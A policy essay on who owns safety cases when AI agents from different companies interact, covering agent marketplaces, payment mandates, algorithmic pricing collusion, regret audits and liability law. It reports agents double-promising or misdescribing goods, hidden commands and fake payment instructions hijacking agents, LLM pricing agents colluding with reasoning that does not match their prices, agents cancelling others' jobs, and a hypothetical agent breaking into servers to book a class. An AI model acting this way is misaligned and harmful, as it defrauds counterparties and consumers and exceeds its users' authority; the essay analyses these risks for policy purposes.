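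For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

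This is a problem for the idea that deployers should own the safety case, because an owner who can't tell that an agent is doing badly has no reason to revise the case. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but these instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those employees' higher asking prices. However, the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and all the agents came from one company.

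*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals for protecting people with weaker agents. One is a basic agent service for everyone, and another is a system of credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Somebody would have to measure that ability, and a household could not do it.

### Agents that cheat and agents that fall for it

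Owners' instructions matter much more when they create pressure or ask for dishonesty. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) built a second-hand market of 100 simulated traders, with stock taken from real eBay listings. It ran all the agents on one model for 30 simulated days, then switched 20 of them to the model being tested for another week. The 45 runs covered every combination of three starting markets, five tested models and three sets of instructions, and 18 of them mixed OpenAI's models with DeepSeek's.

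Accepting an offer in this market did not reserve the item, so sellers had to keep track of what they had promised. Under ordinary instructions, which told the agents to describe their goods truthfully, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total. The researchers then told agents to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. The number rose to 107, although the new instructions did not ask the agents to break any rules. Each conversation could look reasonable on its own, and neither buyer could see the other's conversation.

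In a third set of runs, the researchers told the 20 agents to get money out of other traders by, for example, selling things they did not own. Sellers completed 33.4% of their agreed deals with an unavailable or misdescribed item, up from 15.4%. The share was 55.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33.

The deployer may therefore profit from the harm that its safety case should rule out, while a stranger bears the loss. Wang and colleagues also recalculated earnings, assuming that any buyer who inspected a bad item would notice the problem and refuse it. Cheating then earned $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 for ordinary trading. An inspection rule could remove most of the incentive to cheat, but the marketplace would have to impose it.

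Businesses can also trick other owners' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by a group mostly from Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors, with an agent acting for each. It tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Qwen family and reported results for each model. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to these tricks. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden commands often diverted all the payments to the cheating business.

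*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) found a similar spread among eight models. A false payment instruction planted in a service's description fooled GPT-4o in 68% of trials and the small Claude 3 Haiku in none. A deployer can avoid much of this danger by choosing its model well, but it would need results like these to do so.

In the Microsoft study, customers' agents favored the first offer they received, whichever model they used. They took it 60 to 100% of the time and seldom took the third, so a business gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better meal or a lower price. Longer search results also reduced the total benefit to customers, which fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the marketplace listed 100 businesses instead of three. An owner could tell its agent to wait for three offers, but the marketplace controls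 how many results appear and could release all the offers at once. Newer models may be less affected by the order of offers and the number of results.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Even if every owner chooses a good model and gives it honest instructions, the agents may together serve their owners badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent act for everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings. Each request was easy on its own, but the users were competing for something scarce. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient also got a new one.

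| What the users shared | Separate agents | One agent for all | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI use among 4 to 16 researchers | 30% | 64% | A lead agent told to maximise the value of the work |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | 71% | 84% | Telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day |
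| A group meal order or booking | Met a user's special request about half as often | Met it about twice as often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The causes varied. In the budget setting, many agents never did anything, especially in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues report these figures by model, but if agents running on different models had shared one budget, the owners of those that interfered less would probably have lost work.

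In the group orders, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A message about it went to the ordering agent in at least 94% of cases. But that agent often ordered before the message arrived, and had the request in view only 47 to 67% of the time. More than half of the Claude teams' runs also included an invented claim about a person.

Most of these problems could be fixed, but seldom by one owner alone. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, above that of the single agent. But the researchers gave the same instructions to every patient's agent, which a clinic might be able to require but a patient could not. For the group orders, they reran cases that had failed. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 cases, compared with 47% when only one agent could check out and 46% when nothing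 was changed. Blocking checkout was the useful change, but it was made to the ordering platform, which none of the users controlled.

### What a payment record proves

Payment companies have a more limited way to hold deployers to what they authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that its user approved a purchase. Bansal and colleagues note that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user allowed. Anyone who receives a mandate can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

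*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes how this works. When the user is not present, a purchase goes roughly as follows:

1. The user signs *open* mandates, which authorise the agent to shop within stated limits, and leaves.
2. The agent finds a merchant and agrees on the goods and the price. The merchant signs this checkout.
3. Software turns the signed checkout into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document. The hash goes into two *closed* mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment.
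4. The closed mandates receive a signature, made either with the user's own credential or with a key held by a trusted company that provides the agent.
5. The payment goes through, and the receipts join the mandates as evidence of who agreed to what.

This record can settle a dispute about whether the user authorised a purchase, but not about whether the deal was good. Suppose a user authorises up to $150 for running shoes that the shop sells for $100. The shop's agent asks about the budget, the user's agent reveals it, and they settle on $140, with every signature valid. Zhu and colleagues saw buyer agents make this mistake. The agents disclosed a generous budget, the seller raised its price to match, and the buyer paid more than the retail price.

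The record also cannot show that the agent's choice was free of manipulation. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) planted text that changed how shopping agents using AP2 ranked products. The mandates protect an order from tampering once the agent has chosen it, but this manipulation happens earlier. A failed negotiation leaves even less evidence, because without an agreement there is no checkout to sign.

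Even the proof of authority depends on software that the deployer does not control. Louck found 33 flaws in three platforms for agent commerce, 14 of them in AP2. He demonstrated one of the AP2 flaws in a running system and established the others by analysing Google's published reference code. According to *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (Antipov, 2026), the AP2 flaws included weak checks on who receives the money, and 11 of the 14 were not limited to a single version of the code. Louck notified Google on 6 July 2026.

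These flaws do not depend on the agent's model, so a careful owner cannot avoid them by choosing a better one. Some arise when software checks that a payment is still unused but records its use slightly later. In one of Louck's tests, a gap of only a tenth of a millisecond between the two steps let two simultaneous processes spend the same money twice in 30% of trials. An agent with a $100 limit might then spend $200.

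### Deployers' duties in the EU

European law gives deployers duties, but these apply to few trading agents. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act covers deployers of "high-risk" systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council have both backed a delay to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list.

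That list includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary buying and selling. An agent that selects freelancers and negotiates their pay would probably count as high-risk, while one that buys their office furniture would not. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer, so a household that uses a shopping agent has no duties under Article 26.

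Where Article 26 does apply, it mostly requires deployers to use the system as instructed and monitor it for problems. It does not require them to argue in advance that their agent will behave safely among other companies' agents. Article 27 comes closer, since it requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. But an unfair price or a failed deal rarely affects those rights. After Project Deal, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Ordinary contract and consumer law still applies, but it mostly determines who pays after a bad bargain.

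### A safety case for a café

Most deployers could not write a full safety case even if the law required one. Buhl and colleagues could place the burden on frontier developers partly because there are few of them and they are rich. Large deployers might manage something similar. A supermarket chain that made 10,000 purchases without a serious failure could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.03%, using the same rule as before (three divided by the number of clean runs). A household that made 30 purchases without a serious failure could claim only that its rate was below about 10%. Both estimates would soon be out of date if suppliers kept changing their agents.

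A short standard safety argument might be enough for small deployers. A developer or marketplace would write it once, and each owner would fill in the limits. For a café whose agent buys flour, the argument might be that the agent can spend at most €200 per order, can buy only from approved suppliers, and stops when the owner tells it to. The café can therefore lose at most €200 on an order. If the payment system enforces the limits correctly, they hold however the supplier's agent behaves, so nobody has to inspect that agent's model.

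Now suppose the supplier's agent refuses to go below €210. The café's agent declines, as it should. The café has no flour on Saturday and loses €900 in sales. Every limit worked, but the argument was wrong about the worst case because it counted only what the agent could spend. As with the two agents that each demanded 60 of 100 dollars, the harm came from failing to reach a deal.

A higher limit would have saved this deal but might make others worse. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got an average discount nearly nine percentage points smaller than buyers with small budgets did. The best limit depends on the lowest price the supplier would accept, which the café does not know. Other safeguards can also prevent agreement. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two Claude Sonnet 5 agents had only four messages to agree on a price, and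 both got nothing because a safeguard blocked the trade.

A better standard argument would include a plan for failed negotiations. The café could require its agent to report by four o'clock if it had no deal, and then to order from a second supplier at a list price of €240. If that supplier had flour, the failed negotiation would cost the café €40 more than its usual limit instead of €900 in lost sales. Only the café could supply this plan, since neither developer knows what a missed delivery would cost the café or who else sells flour nearby.

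The plan would still protect only the café. Its agent could agree to buy from two suppliers and then cancel one order, all within its spending limit. The sellers in BazaarBench did something similar when they promised one item to several buyers. A rule against double commitments would be easy to add, but the café has little reason to do so unless the marketplace requires it.

The plan could also fail if many cafés used it. Suppose 100 of them rely on the same standard argument and the main supplier installs an agent that bargains harder. At four o'clock, 100 orders reach the same backup supplier, which has enough flour for 20. No café could have predicted this from its own records, and all of them stayed within their limits. The marketplace's operator could see how many cafés had named the same backup, and whoever wrote the standard argument could have told them to choose different ones.

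## Pricing algorithms: harm when every firm follows the rules

When an agent overpays or fails to reach a deal, its owner has a reason to fix it, but pricing software can harm customers while every firm using it profits. Competing sellers' programs can arrive at high prices even though no firm asked for them and the programs never exchanged a message. One group of researchers has proposed a test for this that needs only a single seller's records. If it works, each firm could answer for its own part in a harm that arises between firms.

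### How programs learn to punish a price cut

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $10, and each can charge either $14 or $16. A hundred customers come every day. If the prices are equal, each shop gets 50. If one shop is cheaper, it gets 90. The table gives shop A's daily profit.

| | Shop B charges $14 | Shop B charges $16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges $14** | $200 | $360 |
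| **Shop A charges $16** | $60 | $300 |

A earns more that day by charging $14, whatever B charges, and the same is true for B. Two shops that look only one day ahead will therefore each charge $14 and earn $200. They would each earn $300 if both charged $16.

Now let each shop use Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of scores. Each score estimates what a price will earn, today and later, given what both shops charged yesterday. The program usually picks the price with the best score, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects the score afterwards. High prices can then take hold as follows:

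1. Both shops charge $16. A's program tries $14 and earns $360 that day instead of $300.
2. B earns only $60. Its program has learned that $14 works better after a day like that, so it cuts its price too.
3. Both charge $14 for the next two days. Over the three days A earns 360 + 200 + 200 = $760, compared with $900 if it had left its price alone.
4. A's program lowers its score for cutting the price when both shops charge $16. B's program learns the same from its own experiments.
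5. The programs also learn that going back to $16 pays in the long run, so prices recover.

Nobody wrote a threat into either program, and the only signal between the shops was the price itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. This still happened when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the programs typically captured about 70% of the profit gap between competition and monopoly. For the two shops, that would mean about $270 a day instead of $200.

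Some economists doubt that Q-learning programs systematically learn to collude in this way. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes simpler programs that cannot remember past prices and so cannot punish rivals. These programs sometimes still end up with high prices because they treat a rival's changing behaviour as fixed. In both cases customers pay too much, and an inspector would not find a plan to collude in the code.

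### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers relied on adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters.

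In the 2020 working-paper version, Assad reported that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, discuss in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) the possibility that a shared software supplier could coordinate the stations that use it. It is hard to distinguish this from independent learning by looking at prices alone.

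Language models remove some of the practical obstacles to collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. But a language model can start setting prices from a few written instructions. Fish and colleagues found that commercial models reached high prices without being told to collude, much as Claude agents did in Anthropic's pricing game.

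*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most of these experiments used identical or nearly identical sellers. Real competitors are likely to use different models, instructions and data. These differences seem to weaken collusion but not end it. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that agents raised prices by about 22% when they were alike and by 7 to 10% when they differed.

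Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably expose the problem. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's stated reasoning was openly cooperative, but it did not match what drove the model's prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing still kept prices above the competitive level.

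### Why courts often find no offence

American courts generally punish price-fixing only if the firms agreed to it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that firms keeping prices high merely by anticipating one another's reactions are engaged in *tacit collusion*, which the Supreme Court has called "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer a conspiracy from similar prices only with other evidence that the firms did not act independently.

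This rule has a practical basis. A judge can order competitors to stop meeting or exchanging price lists, but it is much harder to order a shop to set its prices without considering how the shop across the road will respond. Any sensible owner considers this, and a program that learns from experience also adjusts its prices to how rivals respond.

If the two shops bought their programs separately and set them only to maximise profit, a court would find no meeting, message or promise between the shops. The customers who paid $16 instead of $14 would probably have no claim, and neither shop had to argue beforehand that its program would behave well alongside the other's.

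### Sellers who share a supplier

Authorities have made more progress where competitors use the same company's software. RealPage, an American company, recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued it, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents.

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it barred RealPage from using landlords' current private data to recommend rents and required any private data used to train its software to be at least a year old. RealPage also accepted three years of outside monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

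Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that in October 2026 a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and the settlements did not decide whether they had broken the law.

California went further with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. The law prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines a common pricing algorithm as one that has two or more users and draws on competitors' data. Public data counts too, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

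AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case, because people who sue under California's antitrust law now need only describe a plausible conspiracy, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether federal courts will apply this lower standard. Since a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that in practice the law may prohibit little that was legal before.

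New York's law is narrower but stricter: it covers only residential rents and, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*, bars software from pooling landlords' data of any type to set them. RealPage sued to block the law before it took effect on 15 December 2025, arguing that banning advice violates the company's right to free speech. In February 2026, Perlman reported in *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law* that the company was opposing the state's request to dismiss the suit.

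These measures do little about sellers whose systems are independent. If two shops each run their own program, and each program learns only from its own shop's sales and the other shop's public prices, there is no shared supplier to regulate and no private data to protect. The case is harder when both shops' agents run on the same general-purpose language model. The model has more than one user and may read competitors' prices, so it could arguably count as a common pricing algorithm under California law, but anyone bringing a case would still have to show conspiracy or coercion.

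Banning all indirect communication between pricing programs would probably go too far. In a 2026 paper on regulation and learning, Hartline, Wang and Zhang proved that in some markets, programs that make full use of what they learn will inevitably pick up valuable information from one another's behaviour. They criticise the California and New York laws on this ground, though the criticism seems less relevant to California's, which leaves a firm free to learn from its own sales. The researchers support tests based on sellers' actual data and closer scrutiny of shared suppliers.

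### Testing one seller on its own records

The test that Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed relies on *regret*. A seller's regret is what the best alternative would have earned minus what the seller actually earned.

Suppose both shops charge $16 for 100 days. Shop A earns $30,000. If it had charged $14 throughout while B still charged $16, it would have earned $36,000. Its regret is $6,000, which is $60 a day, or 60 cents for each of the 100 daily customers. Now suppose both shops charge $14. A earns $20,000, and it would have earned only $6,000 by charging $16. It could not have done better, so its regret is zero.

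The calculation leaves B's prices as they were, even if B would have retaliated against a price cut by Shop A. This choice is deliberate. Fear of retaliation is what keeps prices high, so a seller cannot use it as an excuse.

Comparing a seller's record with a single fixed price can miss ways the seller could have earned more. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers, whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20 and whose competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. One seller can recognise customers unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its competitor. No single price would have earned it more, so by this comparison it has no regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

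The audit therefore uses *calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, which measures how much more profit the seller could have made by replacing each price it used with another price on the same occasions. If the seller has a cost of *c* per unit and would sell *x*(*p*) units at price *p* in a given round, its profit at that price is *u*(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*). Calibrated regret is the largest possible average of *u*(σ(*p*)) − *u*(*p*) over all rounds, where *p* is the price charged in each round and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another.

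This measure lets sellers respond to the same information. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, when they expect more guests, as long as each hotel's weekday price is the best response to that demand.

### What a pass guarantees

A regulator chooses a limit on regret, say 20 cents per customer, and a level of confidence, say 95%. The test then guarantees that a seller with regret of 20 cents or less will pass at least 95% of the time if it has collected enough data, and that a seller with regret of 40 cents or more will fail at least 95% of the time. Between 20 and 40 cents, either result is possible. The colluding shops have regret of 60 cents, so they should fail.

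The guarantee about the market requires every seller's regret to shrink towards zero. Their prices then approach a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which no seller could gain by responding differently to the information its own prices reveal. Nisan and Zerah proved that, in a market with two identical sellers and a standard model of demand, nearly all prices end up within two steps of the competitive price if the sellers choose from a list that includes prices on both sides of it. With prices in steps of 10 cents, that means within 20 cents.

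In other markets the guarantee is weaker. Hartline and colleagues proved that sellers with vanishing regret can keep setting prices away from a Nash equilibrium, the usual benchmark for competitive prices. It also isn't enough for one seller to pass. If a competitor keeps charging a very high price, a seller's best response may be a fairly high price too. That seller would pass and the competitor would fail, but customers would overpay at both.

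The original test makes several assumptions:

- The seller's cost stays the same, and the regulator knows a range that contains it.
- Raising a price never increases sales.
- The seller chooses from a fixed list of prices and tries each one with some minimum probability.
- The seller records those probabilities, the prices it actually charged and how much it sold.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), Hartline, Wang and Zhang later dropped the requirement to try every price. Where data are missing, they assume the worst about what the seller could have earned.

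A seller can find out before the audit whether its program will pass. Known learning methods make calibrated regret shrink towards zero whatever the other sellers do. Chassang and Ortner have also proposed a "pricing wrapper", a second program that monitors the first so that the combination has low regret. A seller might be able to use one with a language model, which has not been proven to have low regret on its own.

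### Harm that the audit can miss

The simplest way to cheat is to claim higher costs. If shop A claimed that the product cost $11.50 instead of $10, it would appear to earn $225 a day at either price while B charged $16. Its regret would appear to be zero, so charging $16 would look competitive. The regulator could catch this only if it knew the cost was below $11.50. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations and suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each industry.

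The audit must also estimate, from occasional experiments, what a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge. If a program charges $14 to one customer in 20, the audit counts each sale at that price 20 times, so a few unusual customers can distort the result.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how stable demand is. For the two-price shop, with a limit of 20 cents, 95% confidence and each price tried at least 5% of the time, the published formula requires about 115 million customers. A shop with 100 customers a day would need more than 3,000 years to reach that number, and an online retailer with a million a day would need about four months. The formula requires so many because it has to work however demand changes from one customer to the next. If demand and B's price are stable, an ordinary price experiment would be enough. The smaller shop could run one in a month with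 3,000 customers, showing the lower price to 150 of them, which is enough to estimate the profit from that price to within about 20 cents per customer.

Real demand is rarely that stable, and regulators may struggle to tell a change in demand from a collusive pattern. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) explores whether an audit could work without any information about demand.

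Some harm may not appear in any single seller's record. Xu and colleagues consider an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If two bidders each independently bid a random amount between zero and one dollar, the higher bid averages 67 cents. If they always bid the same random amount, it averages 50 cents. Each bidder's own bids look the same in both cases, but the person selling the item receives a quarter less in the second. Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits may miss this too if honest bidders' behaviour already varies a lot for unexplained reasons, though part of that argument remains a conjecture.

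The researchers also tested 20 language models from 19 developers in simulated auctions. Even after they accounted for everything an auditor could see, bids from two agents running on the same model were weakly correlated, at 0.053. For agents running on different models, the correlation was close to zero. The effect is much too small to cause the loss in the example, but it suggests that this danger comes mainly from competitors using the same model. A seller may not know which model its competitors use, but the model's developer could find out how many of them are its customers, and a regulator could ask for that information.

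### Who could own a pricing argument

For sellers with independent systems, the regret audit makes the deployer a credible owner of the safety case. A shop knows its own costs, prices and sales, and it can choose a program with low regret without ever seeing its competitor's. The developers in the division of 100 dollars could not do this, because their results depended on the practice partner they had chosen. The shop can promise low regret against any competitor, and if every shop keeps that promise, the guarantee about the market follows. Someone still has to check that they all do, and a regulator is a natural choice for that job.

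When competitors share a supplier, the supplier should own much more of the safety case. A landlord cannot see how RealPage's software uses other landlords' data, but RealPage can. A marketplace that recommends prices to its sellers is in a similar position. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could record the costs its sellers report and require prices that are competitive for those costs. This would make it harder for a seller to overstate its costs in the audit.

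The approach does not carry over easily to negotiation. Measuring regret would detect the original failure to divide 100 dollars. Each agent demanded 60 and got nothing, but a demand of 40 would have succeeded, so each had a regret of 40. However, two agents that both demanded 100 would pass the test without ever reaching a deal, because neither could have gained by asking for less, so neither would have any regret.

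Real negotiations also lack a short list of alternatives to compare. An agent can change its offer, its wording, its timing or what it reveals, and the record does not show how the other side would have answered a different choice. Researchers have not established a comparable test for open-ended bargaining. A developer could replay a negotiation from the same point with different messages, but it would need the other company's model, the instructions that model was following and the lowest price it was allowed to accept.

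## Courts: who pays when no one argued safety in advance

People harmed by two AI agents can still sue even if no firm had to argue beforehand that the agents would be safe together. The prospect of paying damages might make firms careful without a safety case. But for that to happen, a court must be able to connect the harm to a firm, and the firm must expect to pay enough to make prevention worth its cost. Both conditions are harder to meet when the harm arises between agents from different developers.

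### A booking that became a break-in

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), considers how courts would handle a hypothetical accident. IMDA drew on a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff.

In the story, Company Y sells a personal assistant, an AI agent that operates a computer the way a person would. Y built it from one company's language model and another company's tool for controlling a browser. In its terms, Y warns that the agent may do unexpected things and makes users responsible for whatever it does. Alice, a customer, keeps a document containing her personal and credit card details with a cloud provider, Z. She gives the agent access to the document and tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive.

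Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up. Z and its customers want compensation.

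Under the law of negligence, they would have to prove four things about whomever they sue:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed them a duty to take care. The group agreed that carelessness could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. But Y has no relationship with them, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than it reasonably should have. This depends on what each party controlled. The model's developer could train it to refuse illegal acts, and Y could test the agent and build in human approval. The browser tool worked as designed. Alice had told the agent to ask, and the group questioned whether an ordinary user should have to watch an agent constantly.
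3. **Causation.** The lack of care caused the loss. The agent's behaviour came from its training, Y's design and Alice's instructions together, and its written reasoning may not reflect what actually drove it.
4. **Remoteness.** The type of loss was foreseeable. Hacking a server is a surprising way to book a class.

If Z and its customers prove all four against Y, Y pays. If they prove them against several parties, a court divides the damages among them. But the group thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers bear their own losses.

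Some members thought the fourth step was easier than it looks, because courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether the way it happened was. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee that the agent might cause financial losses, even if it does not foresee that the agent will steal from other accounts. Others argued that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk.

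Under strict liability, Z and its customers would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They would have to prove only that the agent was defective or, in some versions, that it caused the damage. In one version that IMDA describes, victims can claim from any firm in a group set by law, such as the model developer, Y and any business that deployed the agent. The firms then settle their shares among themselves. Since that could take years, the law could also name one firm to pay first. If it named Y, Y would compensate Z and the customers and try to recover part of the money from the model's developer.

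The group disagreed about whether strict liability would be wise. Victims would get paid without having to work out what went wrong inside an opaque system. But firms could face unlimited claims, a firm that tested its agent thoroughly would be as liable as one that did not, and users might become careless. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only harm within one or two "hops" of the agent.

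### Adding a second agent

Now suppose that Alice's agent asks Z's support agent for a document instead of breaking in. Company W built the support agent on a different developer's model. Alice's agent says it needs the document urgently and asks for a link that works without logging in. The support agent confirms that Alice is a customer and creates the link. But the link opens a whole shared folder, so other customers' documents become public.

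Y had tested its agent with support desks that refuse unsafe requests. W had tested its agent with customers who ask for access only to their own files. Both agents passed, but each developer relied on the other side to prevent the mistake without checking whether it would.

| What the customers must prove | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Doubtful for Y, which has no relationship with them | Still doubtful for Y, but easier against Z, which stores their documents and chose the support agent |
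| Breach | The agent did something plainly illegal, and someone may have failed to prevent it | Neither agent did anything plainly illegal, and both passed their tests |
| Causation | Several firms stand behind one agent's act | The leak needed both agents, so each side can blame the other |
| Remoteness | Hacking is a surprising result of booking a class | A leak is an unsurprising result of sharing files |

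The second agent makes remoteness easier to prove and gives the customers a better defendant in Z. The main obstacle becomes breach, because the customers would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested its agent with other companies' agents. Hardly any developers do this, so a court would have to decide after the accident how much testing was enough. If Y had written a safety case, it might have had to state that it relied on support desks to refuse unsafe requests. The customers could then have asked why Y believed they would refuse.

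Strict liability would still work if the law covered the firms behind both agents. If it covered only the firms behind the agent that caused the harm, the parties would again argue about which agent that was. A one-hop limit could also let Y avoid liability, because the support agent made the documents public and Y's agent only asked it to.

Neither approach does much to help a company that loses money because two agents failed to agree. In the earlier example, the café lost €900 in sales when its agent and the supplier's agent could not settle on a price for flour. The supplier had no duty to sell, so the café would have nobody to sue.

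Singapore's courts have already decided one case about a costly interaction between two firms' programs. IMDA recounts that Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update some security credentials. Its software lost access to market prices, and a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. In 2020 the court ruled that the outcome depended on what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood.

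A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen the trades as an error. This test might suit AI agents better, since what a developer knew during training has little bearing on a deal the agent makes a year later. But firms would then be less sure which of their agents' deals were final.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU has moved closer to strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Claimants must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. DataGuidance notes in *EU*, its summary of the directive's publication, that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers.

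The preamble, in the text that the Council of the European Union adopted, contains several points that matter for agents:

- A court should consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products on the one in question, for example in a smart home.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.
- A warning does not make a defective product safe, so Y could not rely on its terms of use.
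- If a defective component makes a product unsafe, the injured person can claim from both the component's maker and the product's maker.

Suppose one company's agent runs the heating in a house and another company's manages the electricity bill. The heating agent turns the boiler on whenever the house gets cold, and the electricity agent turns it off whenever power is expensive. On a freezing night the two agents switch the boiler on and off until it breaks, and the pipes burst and flood the house. The owner could argue that both agents were defective because each manufacturer should have expected a home to contain the other kind of product. If a court agreed, Article 12 of the directive would make the companies jointly liable, so the owner could collect the full amount from either one.

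The rule on connected products comes close to requiring manufacturers to think about other companies' agents in advance, but it covers only effects the manufacturers could reasonably foresee. If the boiler broke because of an odd exchange between two new versions of the agents, both companies could say nobody would have expected it. The owner would answer that both had designed products capable of unexpected behaviour.

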